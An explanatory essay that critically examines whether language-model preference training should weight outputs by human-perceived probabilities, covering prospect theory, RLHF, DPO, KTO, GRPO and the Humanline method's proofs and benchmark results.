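# Should AI objectives use the probabilities people perceive or the true ones?

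## Perceived and true probabilities, and how models are trained on preferences

The true probability of an event is the chance that the best available evidence supports. The perceived probability is the chance that a person's choices reflect. Psychologists and economists have found regular gaps between the two, especially for rare and extreme events. These gaps matter for AI because developers train models on human judgements, and people then let those models advise them or choose for them. Some researchers argue that a training objective should copy the distortion, since the aim is to produce what people value as they see it. Others answer that a system acting for people should use the true probabilities.

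Suppose a person can have $40 for certain or a ticket with a 1% chance of paying $1,000 and otherwise nothing. The ticket's average payout is $10, a quarter of the sure amount. Yet people often act as if long shots like this were worth several times their average, and many would give up the $40. If an assistant has to choose for someone who would do that, and who knows the chance is 1%, should it take the money or the ticket?

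### Expected utility and prospect theory

The textbook answer is the money. A decision-maker who follows expected utility theory gives each outcome a utility, a number for how much it is worth to her, multiplies that number by the outcome's probability, and adds up the products:

EU = p₁·u(x₁) + p₂·u(x₂) + … + pₙ·u(xₙ)

She then picks the option with the largest total. If utility equals dollars, the ticket scores 10 and the money 40. Daniel Bernoulli, who proposed the idea in the eighteenth century, assumed that each further dollar adds less utility than the one before, which makes the ticket worth less than 10 dollars to her. She picks the ticket only if 0.01 × u(1,000) exceeds u(40), which means 1,000 dollars must be worth more than a hundred times as much to her as 40 dollars. A person who needs exactly 1,000 dollars for an operation and can do nothing useful with 40 has good reason to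 take the ticket, and her choice involves no distortion of probability.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* distinguishes between two uses of expected utility, as a normative theory of how people should choose and as a descriptive theory of how they do. As a normative theory, it is the prevailing account of instrumental rationality, or choosing good means to one's ends. A companion entry on its rivals, also under the title *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), lists risk aversion among four major challenges to expected utility.

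Expected utility theory describes people's actual choices poorly. In the standard example, given in *The Psychology of Tail Events* (Barberis, 2013), people typically prefer a 0.001 chance of winning 5,000 dollars to a certain 5 dollars, but also prefer paying 5 dollars to facing a 0.001 chance of losing 5,000. The first choice is like buying a lottery ticket, and the second is like buying insurance. A utility curve that explains one of these preferences has trouble explaining the other.

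Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky devised prospect theory to describe such choices. In *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992), they fitted the cumulative version, which is the relevant one here, to the choices of 25 graduate students. On each trial, a computer showed a gamble beside a list of sure amounts, and the student marked which amounts she preferred to the gamble. A second list, with more closely spaced amounts, narrowed down the sum she considered equal to the gamble. The median student valued a 1% chance of 200 dollars at 10 dollars, five times the average payout, and a 1% chance of 400 dollars at 12 dollars, three times the average payout.

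Two functions do the work in the theory. The value function turns gains and losses, measured from a reference point such as the person's present position, into felt value:

v(x) = x^0.88 for a gain of x
v(−x) = −2.25 · x^0.88 for a loss of x

Because the exponent is below 1, the second hundred dollars adds a little less value than the first. The factor 2.25 represents loss aversion, so losing 100 dollars hurts more than twice as much as gaining 100 dollars pleases. The numbers are medians across the students.

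The weighting function turns probabilities into decision weights, and it is the part of the theory on which the dispute about AI turns:

w(p) = p^g / (p^g + (1 − p)^g)^(1/g)

The formula returns p unchanged when the parameter g (gamma) is 1. The median value of g was 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. For p = 0.01 and g = 0.61, the numerator is about 0.060 and the denominator about 1.090, which gives a weight of 0.055.

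| True probability | Decision weight (g = 0.61) |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.055 |
| 0.10 | 0.19 |
| 0.50 | 0.42 |
| 0.90 | 0.71 |
| 0.99 | 0.91 |

People overweight small chances of winning and underweight large ones, with the crossover at roughly one in three. If value is linear in dollars, the ticket feels worth 0.055 × 1,000 = 55 dollars, so the person gives up 40 dollars for it.

The example is a little fragile, though, because it needs someone whose value function is close to linear. With the median exponent of 0.88, the ticket is worth about 37 dollars to her and she keeps the money. The example also applies the formula outside the range of probabilities, 0.05 to 0.95, in which Tversky and Kahneman called it a good approximation. They warned that people may greatly overweight very small probabilities or neglect them altogether. They also offered the theory only to describe how people choose,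 without suggesting that people ought to choose this way.

The theory applies the weighting function to cumulative probabilities, meaning the chance of getting an outcome at least as good as a given one. Weighting each probability separately can imply that a person prefers a gamble that is plainly worse than another. It also works poorly for gambles with many outcomes, because the weights may not add up to 1.

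The weight of a gain is therefore w(chance of at least that much) minus w(chance of more). *Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025), a proposal to build human probability weighting into the training of language models, illustrates this with a gamble that offers a 60% chance of 50 dollars and a 20% chance of 100 dollars. The chance of winning at least 50 dollars is 0.8, and the chance of winning 100 dollars is 0.2. With g = 0.61, w turns these into about 0.61 and 0.26. The 100 dollars therefore gets a weight of 0.26, up from its probability of 0.2, and the 50 dollars gets the difference, 0.35, down from 0.6.

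In the cumulative theory, people overweight rare outcomes only when they are also extreme. A 1% chance of the best outcome gets a weight of 0.055. If the same 1% sits in the middle of the range, with a 49% chance of a better gain, its weight is w(0.50) − w(0.49), or about 0.005, which is half its true probability.

### Three meanings of "perceived probability"

Writers use the phrase for at least three different things, which can pull in opposite directions.

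A belief error is a mistaken estimate of how likely something is, such as thinking a lottery ticket wins 2% of the time when it wins 1% of the time. Barberis cites a 1978 study in which people significantly overestimated how often rare causes of death occur, probably because people judge frequency by how easily examples come to mind, and plane crashes come to mind easily because they make the news. The same habit can also lead people to underestimate a risk. Before 2008, few people could remember conditions like those of 2005 or 2006 ending in a full-blown financial crisis, and most thought one highly improbable.

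A decision weight is the influence an outcome has on a choice, and it can differ from the outcome's probability even when the person knows that probability exactly. Kahneman and Tversky told their participants the odds, so false beliefs cannot explain the choices. People often confuse overweighting an outcome with overestimating its probability, and Barberis addresses this in a footnote. He gives an example in which a person does both. An event has a true probability of 0.001, but she judges it to be 0.002 and then gives it more weight than 0.002 when she decides. The 1992 formula would give a weight of about 0.022, though it may be unreliable for probabilities this small. Much of the later argument depends on Barberis's remark that overestimation is a mistake, while it is less clear that overweighting is one.

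Outside the laboratory, mistaken beliefs about probabilities are hard to tell apart from probability weighting. A household that pays extra for a low insurance deductible may think a claim is likelier than it is, or may know the odds and give the bad outcome extra weight. Barberis concedes that every application of probability weighting he reviews, from share prices to annuities, can also be explained by beliefs.

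The remaining meaning of "perceived probability" is an impression formed from few samples. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) gave six choice problems to 100 students at the Technion in Haifa. Half of the students read the payoffs and their probabilities. The other half saw two buttons and pressed them as often as they liked, drawing one payoff with each press, before making a single choice for real money. One problem offered 3 points for certain or a 10% chance of 32 points. Of the students who read the description, 48% took the gamble, compared with 20% of those who pressed the buttons.

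The button-pressers drew a median of 15 times per problem, split between the two buttons, and 18 of the 25 who faced this problem never saw the 32-point prize. Across all six problems, 78% of the sampling students saw the rare event less often than its probability implies. Small samples often miss rare events. Someone who tried the 1,000-dollar ticket 15 times would have an 86% chance of never seeing it win, and might reasonably conclude that it never does. Sampling luck is only part of the explanation, as Barberis notes, and researchers have not settled the rest.

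So a person who reads about the ticket tends to overvalue it, and one who learns about it by trying it tends to undervalue it. "Use the probabilities people perceive" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies how people got their information. The distinctions also matter for interpreting experiments. Earlier work had suggested that people overestimate rare events when asked about them but underweight the same events when they choose. Szollosi, Liang and Konstantinidis (2019) re-examined this in *Simultaneous Underweighting and Overestimation of Rare Events* and found that people's beliefs and choices agreed, but could fail to match the environment.

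### Two uses of a model of distortion

A developer with a model of how people distort probabilities can use it to interpret human data or to set what the system maximises. Most confusion in this area comes from mixing up these two uses.

Suppose the records show that the person took the ticket over the 40 dollars. If an assistant assumes she weighed the prize by its true probability, it has to conclude that 1,000 dollars is worth over a hundred times as much to her as 40. If it applies the 1992 weighting function instead, it can conclude only that 1,000 dollars is worth more than about 18 times as much to her (1 divided by 0.055), which is unremarkable because 1,000 dollars is 25 times as much money.

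The naive reading also leads to bad choices in other decisions. If the assistant fits the usual power curve to a hundredfold difference in utility, it will turn down a certain 600 dollars for a coin flip that could win 1,000. The person values money linearly and gives the coin flip a weight of 0.42, so she would have taken any certain amount above 420 dollars instead. Modelling her distortion is therefore worthwhile even for a developer who doesn't want to reproduce it.

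The developer must also decide which probabilities the assistant's objective uses. The assistant may interpret her past choices through the weighting function, infer that she values money roughly in proportion to the amount, and then decide with the true 1%, in which case it takes the 40 dollars. Or the developer may put the weighting function into the objective, so that the assistant counts the 1% as 5.5% and takes the ticket, as she would have done. Everyone in the dispute can agree that people distort probabilities and that good inference should allow for it, and still disagree about whether the assistant should take the ticket.

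In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) make a similar distinction for knowledge in general. They want a language model to be aware of a misconception that half of all people hold, but not to assert it in half of its answers on the subject.

### How developers train a model on preferences

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, then draws one. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so the model defines a probability distribution over answers. During training, this distribution is called the policy. Here, the true probability of an answer is the probability that the policy produces it.

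Training on preferences shifts the policy towards answers that people, or a stand-in for people, rate highly. To track the shift, developers compare the policy with an unchanged copy of the model, called the reference model. The usual measure is the log ratio, which is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. The log ratio is zero if training has left the answer's probability unchanged, about 0.69 (log 2) if training has doubled it, and about −0.69 if training has halved it.

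The established recipe is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Rafailov and colleagues set out in three stages. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on good examples of the task. They then have this model write pairs of answers and ask people which answer in each pair is better. From these comparisons they train a reward model, a separate network that reads an answer and returns a score. The scores have to explain the comparisons, and the link between them is normally the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952:

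probability that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(reward of A − reward of B)))

If the two answers have equal rewards, the person is equally likely to pick either. If A's reward is one point higher, the person picks A 73% of the time. The model developers use to interpret preference data therefore already allows for raters occasionally picking the worse answer, but it has no term for a bias that is always in the same direction.

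In the last stage the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the average of

reward − β × log ratio

The subtracted part is a penalty for straying from the reference model. Its average over the policy's own answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, and β sets how strong the penalty is. The reward model is accurate only for answers that resemble those it learned from. Without the penalty, the policy could drift to strange text that the reward model overrates, or collapse into a single high-scoring reply.

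Many developers also use clipping to limit how far one batch of data can move the policy. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) made the technique common. In PPO, the policy writes a batch of answers, and the algorithm then uses that batch for multiple updates. For each token, the algorithm divides the probability under the updated policy by the probability under the policy that wrote the batch. Suppose the developers set the permitted range for this ratio at 0.8 to 1.2. The algorithm stops pushing a token's probability up once the ratio passes 1.2, and stops pushing it down once the ratio falls below 0.8. It can still correct changes in the wrong direction, so if an undesirable token has reached 1.3, the update still pushes its probability down.

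This form of RLHF is online training, because the policy keeps producing new answers that must be scored as it learns. In offline training, the developers fix the dataset beforehand, and its answers come from another source, such as a different model or human writers. Offline training is cheaper and simpler, but the data may not resemble what the policy would now write.

### DPO, KTO and GRPO

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, removes the separate reward model. Under the penalised objective above, the best possible policy gives each answer its reference probability multiplied by e^(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging this equation gives the reward of an answer as β times its log ratio, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in a comparison of two answers to the same prompt, so developers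 can put log ratios straight into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjust the policy until the formula predicts the human choices. Each update makes the preferred answer more probable and the rejected one less, with the strongest effect where the policy currently ranks the pair the wrong way round. The pairs usually come from a fixed dataset.

Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) needs only a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down on single answers. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) apply prospect theory's value function to the log ratio instead of to money. The reference point is the policy's average log ratio, which they estimate with little computation by pairing prompts with answers to other prompts. A good answer has a high value when its log ratio is above that point, and a bad answer has a high value when its log ratio is below it. They replace the power function, which proved numerically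 unstable, with an S-shaped logistic curve, so answers far from the reference point have little further effect on training. Two adjustable constants, one for good answers and one for bad, replace the loss-aversion factor of 2.25. They are equal by default, so standard KTO is not loss-averse. The method also omits the weighting function, on the grounds that people never see a language model's full probability distribution.

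*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). PPO needs an extra network, often about as large as the policy, to estimate the expected reward against which each answer is judged. GRPO replaces this network with a group of answers to the same question. The policy writes several answers (64 in the original work), and a reward model or, where answers are checkable, a program scores each one. An answer's advantage is its score minus the group average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one answer in four is right and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the right answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Every token in an answer shares that answer's advantage, and the update uses clipping as in PPO. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*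 (2025), developers often run GRPO with far more samples per prompt than PPO because an advantage is meaningful only relative to the rest of the group. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), on mathematical reasoning with software tools, uses a rule-based checker and drops the KL penalty.

Developers pair each method with a type of data out of habit. They can also run DPO and KTO on fresh samples from the policy, and GRPO on a fixed dataset.

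GRPO, as *DeepSeekMath* describes it, compares the model being trained with two other copies, which papers name differently. The old policy generated the current batch and is used to compute the ratio that gets clipped. The other copy changes much more slowly, and the KL penalty is measured against it. *DeepSeekMath* calls this slower copy the "reference model", while Liu and colleagues call it the baseline and use "reference" for the old policy. Their claim that clipping reproduces a bias in human perception concerns the ratio to the old policy. The *DeepSeekMath* run made only one update per batch, so that ratio was 1 at the start of each update and clipping had no effect.

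## The mathematical argument for training on perceived probabilities

Ethayarajh and colleagues explain in one line that KTO leaves out the weighting function because people do not see a language model's full distribution. Tversky and Kahneman's students knew the odds, but someone who asks a chatbot a question reads one answer, perhaps two. The weighting function has no probabilities to act on because that person doesn't see the other answers the model might have given or how likely each one was.

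Ethayarajh and colleagues did allow for one bias in how people see outputs. They defended KTO's rough estimate of its reference point partly by arguing that people's own estimates would also be rough, and skewed towards outputs they had recently judged. This bias comes from memory and has no particular connection with extreme outcomes.

A year later, Kawin Ethayarajh and Niklas Muennighoff, who had co-written KTO, brought the weighting function back in *Humanline*. They wrote it with Sijia Liu and presented it at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026. The paper describes the earlier omission as an assumption that people perceive the probabilities of a model's outputs accurately, and examines what follows if they don't. This differs slightly from the original reason for the omission, because a person who never sees a distribution hasn't perceived it accurately and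 may have only a vague impression from a few samples, or none at all.

Liu and colleagues concede that it isn't feasible to work out the perceived probability of every possible output, so they assume that the distortion has the same shape as it has for money. The rest of their argument depends on this assumption. In Chicago Booth's *AI Works Better When It's a Little Bit Human*, Ethayarajh defends it by pointing out that the distortion is systematic and similar across people, so it is reasonable to try the same curve on amounts of information instead of dollars. Liu and colleagues acknowledge among the paper's limitations that prospect theory is not guaranteed to extend to generated text, but they accept the risk because their main aim is better training.

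### Log ratios as gains and losses

Prospect theory needs outcomes on a scale with a zero point. Liu and colleagues follow KTO and use the log ratio. An answer that training has made more probable counts as a gain, and one that it has made less probable counts as a loss. The model's utility to a person is then

utility = sum over outputs of (decision weight × value of the log ratio)

The decision weights come from applying the cumulative formula to outputs ranked by log ratio. An "extreme" outcome is therefore an output whose probability is much higher or lower than under the reference model, and it need not be an especially good or bad answer.

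It is hard to find anything in a user's experience that corresponds to the log ratio between the policy and the reference model. She reads the same text whether the ratio is 2 or one half. Before the first training step the two models are identical, so every log ratio is zero, and a brilliant answer and a dangerous one count as equal outcomes. Swapping in a different reference model changes every outcome even though the policy and its answers stay the same.

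The best reply uses the link between log ratio and reward that DPO relies on. Under the optimal policy, the answers to a prompt rank the same by log ratio as by reward, which stands in for what people value. If β is 0.1, an answer whose reward is one point higher than another's has a log ratio 10 higher.

This works for a finished policy and a fixed reference model, but midway through training, as Ethayarajh and colleagues note, a desirable answer can still have a negative log ratio. The humanline variants also replace the reference model with a recent copy of the policy every few steps, so the log ratio soon measures only what the latest updates changed. Liu and colleagues justify this syncing by arguing that the standard for judging a model moves as the model changes. That is a sensible idea about reference points, but reference points are part of prospect theory's value function, not its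 account of how people weight probabilities. The distinction matters because Liu and colleagues attribute most of their improvement over offline training to syncing.

Even if reward could be measured perfectly, the value function would still be uncertain. Ethayarajh and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the value function for monetary gambles almost certainly differs from the one for text quality.

### How far the training data can stray from perception

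Suppose a developer draws outputs from some distribution Q and averages their values. Perceived utility would average the same values using the decision weights, written ω. Proposition 3.4 limits the difference:

error in utility ≤ (largest absolute value) × √(2 × KL(ω‖Q))

In the proof, the error is a sum of values, each multiplied by the gap between its weight in ω and its weight in Q. The error is therefore at most the largest value times the total of the gaps, and Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, bounds that total in terms of the KL divergence.

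The bound guarantees a small error only when the KL divergence is tiny. In the gamble from the previous section, the true probabilities of winning nothing, 50 dollars and 100 dollars are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, and the decision weights are about 0.39, 0.35 and 0.26. The KL divergence between the two sets is 0.14. If the outcomes have values of 0, 0.5 and 1, the proposition guarantees that a developer who samples at the true probabilities will misjudge perceived utility by no more than 0.54, which is over half the scale. The actual error is 0.07. Guaranteeing an error below 0.05 would require a KL divergence below 0.00125.

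Two of the proof's conditions do not always hold. Liu and colleagues say that prospect theory's value function is bounded, but the power function they define grows without limit. The S-shaped curve in KTO is bounded, so the result holds there. Pinsker's inequality also requires each set of weights to sum to 1. Cumulative weights do so when all the outcomes are gains, but with an even chance of a gain or a loss, the median weights from 1992 are 0.42 and 0.45, which total 0.87. Rescaling the weights to sum to 1 makes the inequality apply, but the scaling factor then shifts as training changes the share of outputs that count as gains.

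Liu and colleagues use Proposition 3.4 to explain why online training usually beats offline training. Fresh samples follow the policy's true probabilities, which the perceived ones loosely track. A dataset from a weaker model contains too many outputs with low log ratios, and one from a stronger model contains too many with high log ratios. Proposition 3.4 doesn't compare online and offline data, although they write in their abstract that they prove the advantage of online sampling. It gives an upper limit on an error, and a limit for online data can't show that the error for offline data is larger. They base the comparison on a sketch of typical curves.

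A fixed dataset could also do better than fresh samples if it included extra outputs from both ends of the range to match the weighting function. Even the "online" data in the *Humanline* experiments on following instructions were a filtered sample of the policy's outputs. The policy wrote eight answers to each prompt, and the developers kept only the ones that a reward model scored highest and lowest.

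The authors could accept all this without weakening their argument much. They hold that the source of the data is incidental, and that even fresh samples fall short because they reflect what the model does instead of what people think it does. They need only the weaker claim that data from a much better or much worse model is usually further from what people perceive. They also say their account complements others, such as the suggestion that online training covers the relevant outputs better.

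### From decision weights to a rejection rule

A developer cannot sample directly from anyone's perceived distribution, but can imitate it by rejection sampling, which draws from an available distribution and keeps each draw with a probability that corrects for the difference between the two distributions. Proposition 4.1 applies this method one token at a time.

An output with probability p has decision weight w(p + T) − w(T), where T is the total probability of all outputs with higher log ratios. Liu and colleagues assume that T is negligible, which leaves w(p). A long answer has a very small p, so the denominator of the weighting function is close to 1 and the weight is roughly p^g. Since p is the product of the answer's token probabilities, p^g is the product of those probabilities each raised to the power g. The sampler can therefore treat tokens separately.

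For each token, the sampler divides the policy's probability by the reference model's. Let M be the largest such ratio for any token at that point in the text. The sampler draws a random number B between 0 and 1 and rejects the token if

ratio < M × B

The sampler draws B from a Beta(g, 1) distribution by raising a uniform random number between 0 and 1 to the power 1/g. A token survives with probability (ratio/M)^g.

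Suppose only three tokens are possible, and g is the 1992 median of 0.61. M is then 3.

| Token | Reference model | Policy | Ratio | Chance of acceptance | Share of accepted tokens | Policy^0.61, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.20 | 0.60 | 3.0 | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| maybe | 0.20 | 0.30 | 1.5 | 0.66 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| no | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.17 |

Suppose the reference model produces "maybe", which has a ratio of 1.5. If the uniform number is 0.4, B is 0.22 and the threshold is 0.67, so the sampler accepts the token. If the uniform number is 0.8, B is 0.69 and the threshold is 2.08, so the sampler rejects it. Over many draws, the sampler accepts "maybe" 66% of the time and "no" 17% of the time. With no distortion (g = 1), those rates would be 50% and 6%. A lower g makes the sampler accept more of the tokens that the policy disfavours.

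The assumption that T is negligible holds only if T is small compared with the output's own probability, not just compared with 1. Suppose an output has a probability of one in a million and the outputs above it have a total probability of one in a thousand. The approximation gives the output a weight of 0.00022, while the full formula gives about 0.0000086, which is 25 times smaller.

The approximation also cannot hold for every output at once. If a model has a million possible outputs, each with a probability of one in a million, the approximate weights add up to 219, but the real ones cannot add up to more than 1. The assumption is exactly right for the very best answer, and Liu and colleagues defend it only for the small minority of answers that are good or bad enough to be worth training towards or away from. But the rule they derive from it applies to every token in the training data.

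Rescaling can partly fix this, because a rejection sampler depends only on the relative sizes of the weights. The result is the policy with all its probabilities raised to the power 0.61. For single tokens, this is the same as sampling at a temperature of 1/0.61, or about 1.64. Developers use higher temperatures to make a model's writing more varied. This is a coherent aim, but it boosts rare outputs wherever they rank. Cumulative prospect theory boosts rare outcomes at the extremes and shrinks those in the middle, so the approximation loses the theory's distinguishing feature.

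Splitting the answer into tokens causes a further mismatch. For example, one complete answer might have a 50% chance, while a hundred others share the remaining 50% equally and all begin with the same token, which differs from the first answer's. Raising the probabilities of whole answers to the power 0.61 and rescaling cuts the first answer's share to 14%. If the sampler works token by token and redraws whatever it rejects, the choice between the two first tokens stays even and the first answer keeps its 50% chance.

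### What the accepted tokens look like

The last two columns of the table ought to match if the rule reproduced the distorted policy, and they don't. The tokens come from the reference model, and the sampler keeps each one in proportion to (policy/reference)^g. Multiplying the two gives

accepted share ∝ reference^(1 − g) × policy^g

which is a blend of the two models. To obtain policy^g, the sampler would have to accept tokens in proportion to policy^g/reference. The proof instead raises both the top and the bottom of the ratio to the power g. That would be correct if the draws came from a reference distribution that had already undergone the same distortion, but ordinary training data has not.

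The difference is greatest when the policy and the reference model agree. Every ratio is then 1, so every token has the same chance of acceptance and the accepted tokens follow the undistorted policy for any g. A humanline variant that syncs at every step stays close to this case by design.

One can still defend the blend as a distribution to train on, because it keeps training near the data while shifting it towards what the policy now prefers. But g then only sets the size of that shift, and there is no reason why its best value should be the number that describes how people value lottery tickets. The blend also assumes that the data resemble the reference model's own output. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption weakens as the two diverge, which they say is part of the reason some offline datasets fail to match online training.

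Actual training uses a modified version of the rule, called humanline sampling. Replacing individual tokens would make an answer incoherent, so rejected tokens stay in the text but have no influence on the update. Each token must also pass a second test, which inverts the ratio, because people may have formed their impressions from either the current policy or the previous one.

The two distortions cancel if both tests use a Beta(g, 1) variable with the same g. A token passes the first test with probability (ratio/M)^g and the second with probability (1/(ratio × N))^g, where N is the largest value of the inverted ratio. The probability of passing both is the product, (1/(M × N))^g, which doesn't depend on the token's ratio. In the table N is 6, so "yes", "maybe" and "no" each pass both tests with a probability of 17%, and the procedure discards tokens at random. Humanline sampling allows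 different parameters for the two tests, which avoids the cancellation. But prospect theory gives no basis for choosing how far apart to set them, because the 1992 experiments measured nothing that corresponds to a current and a previous policy.

### How clipping appears as a limit

Theorem 4.3 supports the main claim that the clipping in PPO and GRPO reproduces a human bias. It starts from humanline sampling and lets the Beta variables take any parameters. To get a lower limit of 0.8 on the ratio when M is 3, Liu and colleagues would set the two parameters to k × 0.8/3 and k × (1 − 0.8/3) and let k grow.

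With k = 10, the parameters are about 2.7 and 7.3, and the threshold M × B averages 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.40. With k = 10,000, the parameters are about 2,667 and 7,333, and the standard deviation falls to 0.013. As k approaches infinity, the threshold stops being random and the sampler rejects every token with a ratio below 0.8. The second test likewise rejects every token with a ratio above 1.2. Tokens outside this range have no effect on the update, just as they have none through PPO's clipped term.

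The theorem is correct as a statement about humanline sampling, but its proof drops the human gamma. In Proposition 4.1, the Beta variable's first parameter was g, between 0 and 1, and its second was 1. A Beta variable can converge to a point strictly between 0 and 1 only if both parameters grow without limit, so the proof has to replace the values that tied the variable to people. The final range depends on an engineer's choice of 0.8 and 1.2, and is the same for a population with a gamma of 0.61 as for one with no distortion.

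The limit doesn't depend on the Beta distribution either. A normally distributed threshold centred on 0.8 would give the same clipping rule as its spread shrank to zero. The theorem establishes only that clipping and the rule from Proposition 4.1 both belong to a very flexible family of random thresholds.

Clipping also works in the opposite direction from prospect theory if the log ratio is the outcome. Tokens with extreme ratios are then extreme outcomes, which get extra weight in prospect theory but none under clipping. This objection has an answer for the lower limit, because a rejection rule corrects for how often the reference model produces each token, as well as expressing the target. The reference model produces tokens with very low ratios far more often than the policy does, so the sampler may have to reject many copies of them even if people overweight them. The same reasoning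 counts against the upper limit, because the reference model produces tokens with high ratios less often than the policy does.

The theorem also covers only the clipped term. PPO and GRPO have an unclipped term too, through which some tokens outside the range still affect the update. Liu and colleagues point this out and give it as their reason for clipping the ratio before it enters the loss. They found that a range of 0.22 to 4.48 worked best for following instructions. They chose it by its results and did not measure how anyone perceives a model's outputs.

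The perceptual reading gains some support from having led Liu and colleagues to a design that performed well in their experiments. The inventors of PPO introduced clipping to keep training stable, but it could work for a different reason. Evidence that the best clipping range depends on how strongly a given group of raters distorts probabilities would favour the perceptual account. If anything, the results on mathematics count against it, because the same clipping range worked there too, although the reward came from formatting and correct answers rather than anyone's perception. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because mathematical reasoning is still expressed in language, which is a human abstraction, but stability is a simpler explanation.

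### Whether perceived utility is the right target

Even if every step held and a developer could train a model to maximise perceived utility exactly, Proposition 3.4 would still take that target for granted. A theory that describes how people choose does not settle what a system should maximise for them.

Suppose one model gives an answer worth 100 to the user 1% of the time and a worthless one otherwise, and another always gives an answer worth 3. If value is linear, the first has a perceived utility of about 5.5, because people overweight its rare success, and the second has 3. A developer who trusts perceived utility picks the first model. Over 1,000 requests, its users can expect answers worth 1,000 in total, whereas the other model would have given them 3,000.

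Reviewers raised a similar doubt about *On Human-Aligned Risk Minimization* (2019), an earlier proposal to build cumulative prospect theory into a classifier's loss. One reviewer for NeurIPS (2019), a machine-learning conference, questioned the assumption that a human measure of risk is a gold standard for fairness. The reviewer observed that people are also terrible at producing random numbers, and that nobody would take that as a model to follow. The summary of the reviews praised the idea as novel but reported that several reviewers could not see why a human risk measure should make a classifier fairer.

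Liu and colleagues could answer on practical grounds. They want better models at lower cost, so distorting the training data is justified if it produces models that people or benchmarks rate more highly. I think this is a good defence of the method, but it makes performance the target and perceived utility only a guide to finding useful loss functions.

The method is also less relevant to the lottery ticket than its language makes it seem. It distorts the chances that a model will produce particular outputs, while the ticket's 1% is the chance of an event in the world. Nothing in the propositions implies that an assistant should count that 1% as 5.5%. A humanline-trained assistant could calculate that the ticket pays 10 dollars on average and recommend taking the 40 dollars.

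## Training experiments with prospect-theory objectives

Ethayarajh and colleagues raised scores on standard tests with KTO, and Liu and colleagues did the same with the humanline variants. It is much less clear that either method works because it resembles human psychology.

### The value function in KTO

Ethayarajh and colleagues trained Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter language model, using several versions of KTO that each changed one feature of the loss. They tested the resulting models on benchmarks including GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

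| Version of KTO | GSM8K | BBH |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| No reference point | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| Value function concave everywhere, as in DPO | 42.5 | 43.2 |
| Value function a straight line (risk-neutral) | 42.0 | 6.1 |
| Bad answers weighted twice as heavily as good ones | 47.0 | 30.5 |
| Good answers weighted twice as heavily as bad ones | 43.0 | 45.3 |

The risk-neutral version, which uses a straight line instead of the human S-shaped curve, did worst. Its BBH score collapsed, but it lost only one or two points on tests of general knowledge and programming, and it scored slightly higher than standard KTO on a multilingual question-answering test. A collapse on one benchmark is limited evidence for the human S-shape, especially because it also has a mechanical explanation. A straight line never flattens out, so training keeps pushing down the probability of a bad answer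 however improbable it already is. The S-shaped curve stops this, but so would many other curves that level off at both ends.

The results on loss aversion don't favor the human tendency to weight losses more heavily than gains. The KTO setting closest to the median human factor of 2.25, which counted bad answers double, scored 22 points below the standard version on BBH. After correcting for unequal numbers of good and bad examples, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend weighting good answers 1 to 1.5 times as heavily as bad ones. They suggest that most benchmarks reward producing good answers more than avoiding bad ones, and that the reverse may hold for tasks such as preventing toxic output. This is a sensible way to choose the weights, but it is based on the task rather than on how people feel about losses.

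Ethayarajh and colleagues also compared two families of losses. They call a loss "human-aware" if it compares an output's log ratio with a reference point and assigns it a value that never falls as the log ratio rises. The definition requires neither loss aversion nor any particular curvature, and both DPO and PPO meet it. Across seven models with 1.4 to 30 billion parameters, two human-aware losses did at least as well as two that were not, though the difference was significant only for models with at least 13 billion parameters. They acknowledge that both families are too varied for this result to show that being human-aware caused the difference.

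### Humanline training for following instructions

Liu and colleagues ran their main experiment on Meta's open model Llama3-8B-Instruct. The offline runs used 10,000 pairs of answers from a fixed dataset. In the online runs, the policy wrote new answers about every 32 updates. The same reward model scored both sets of answers, and the amount of training data was roughly equal. For the offline humanline runs, the researchers used the fixed dataset but replaced the reference model at every update with the policy from one step earlier. They also clipped each token's probability ratio to between 0.22 and 4.48 before computing the loss.

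The test was AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge model, here GPT-4.1, compares each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo. Model judges tend to favour long answers, so the main score is a win rate statistically corrected for length. The table gives this score in per cent, with the raw win rate in brackets.

| Method | Offline | Offline, humanline | Online | Online, humanline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.1 (16.1) | 24.8 (20.2) | 25.0 (23.0) | 26.8 (23.6) |
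| KTO | 17.4 (14.1) | 22.2 (14.7) | 22.5 (19.5) | 22.8 (18.8) |
| GRPO | 15.5 (12.6) | 25.2 (18.1) | 25.1 (18.8) | 26.1 (21.6) |

On the corrected score, the humanline variants closed essentially the whole gap between offline and online training. The improvement over offline training was statistically significant for all three methods. The comparison is cleanest for DPO because its offline and humanline runs used the same learning rate, β and limit on gradient size. For KTO, the humanline run allowed gradients four times as large as the offline run did.

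Humanline DPO matched online DPO, but the comparison is imprecise. The standard error for humanline DPO was about 1.4 points. If the standard error for online DPO was similar and the two errors were independent, the results are compatible with a true difference of nearly 4 points in either direction.

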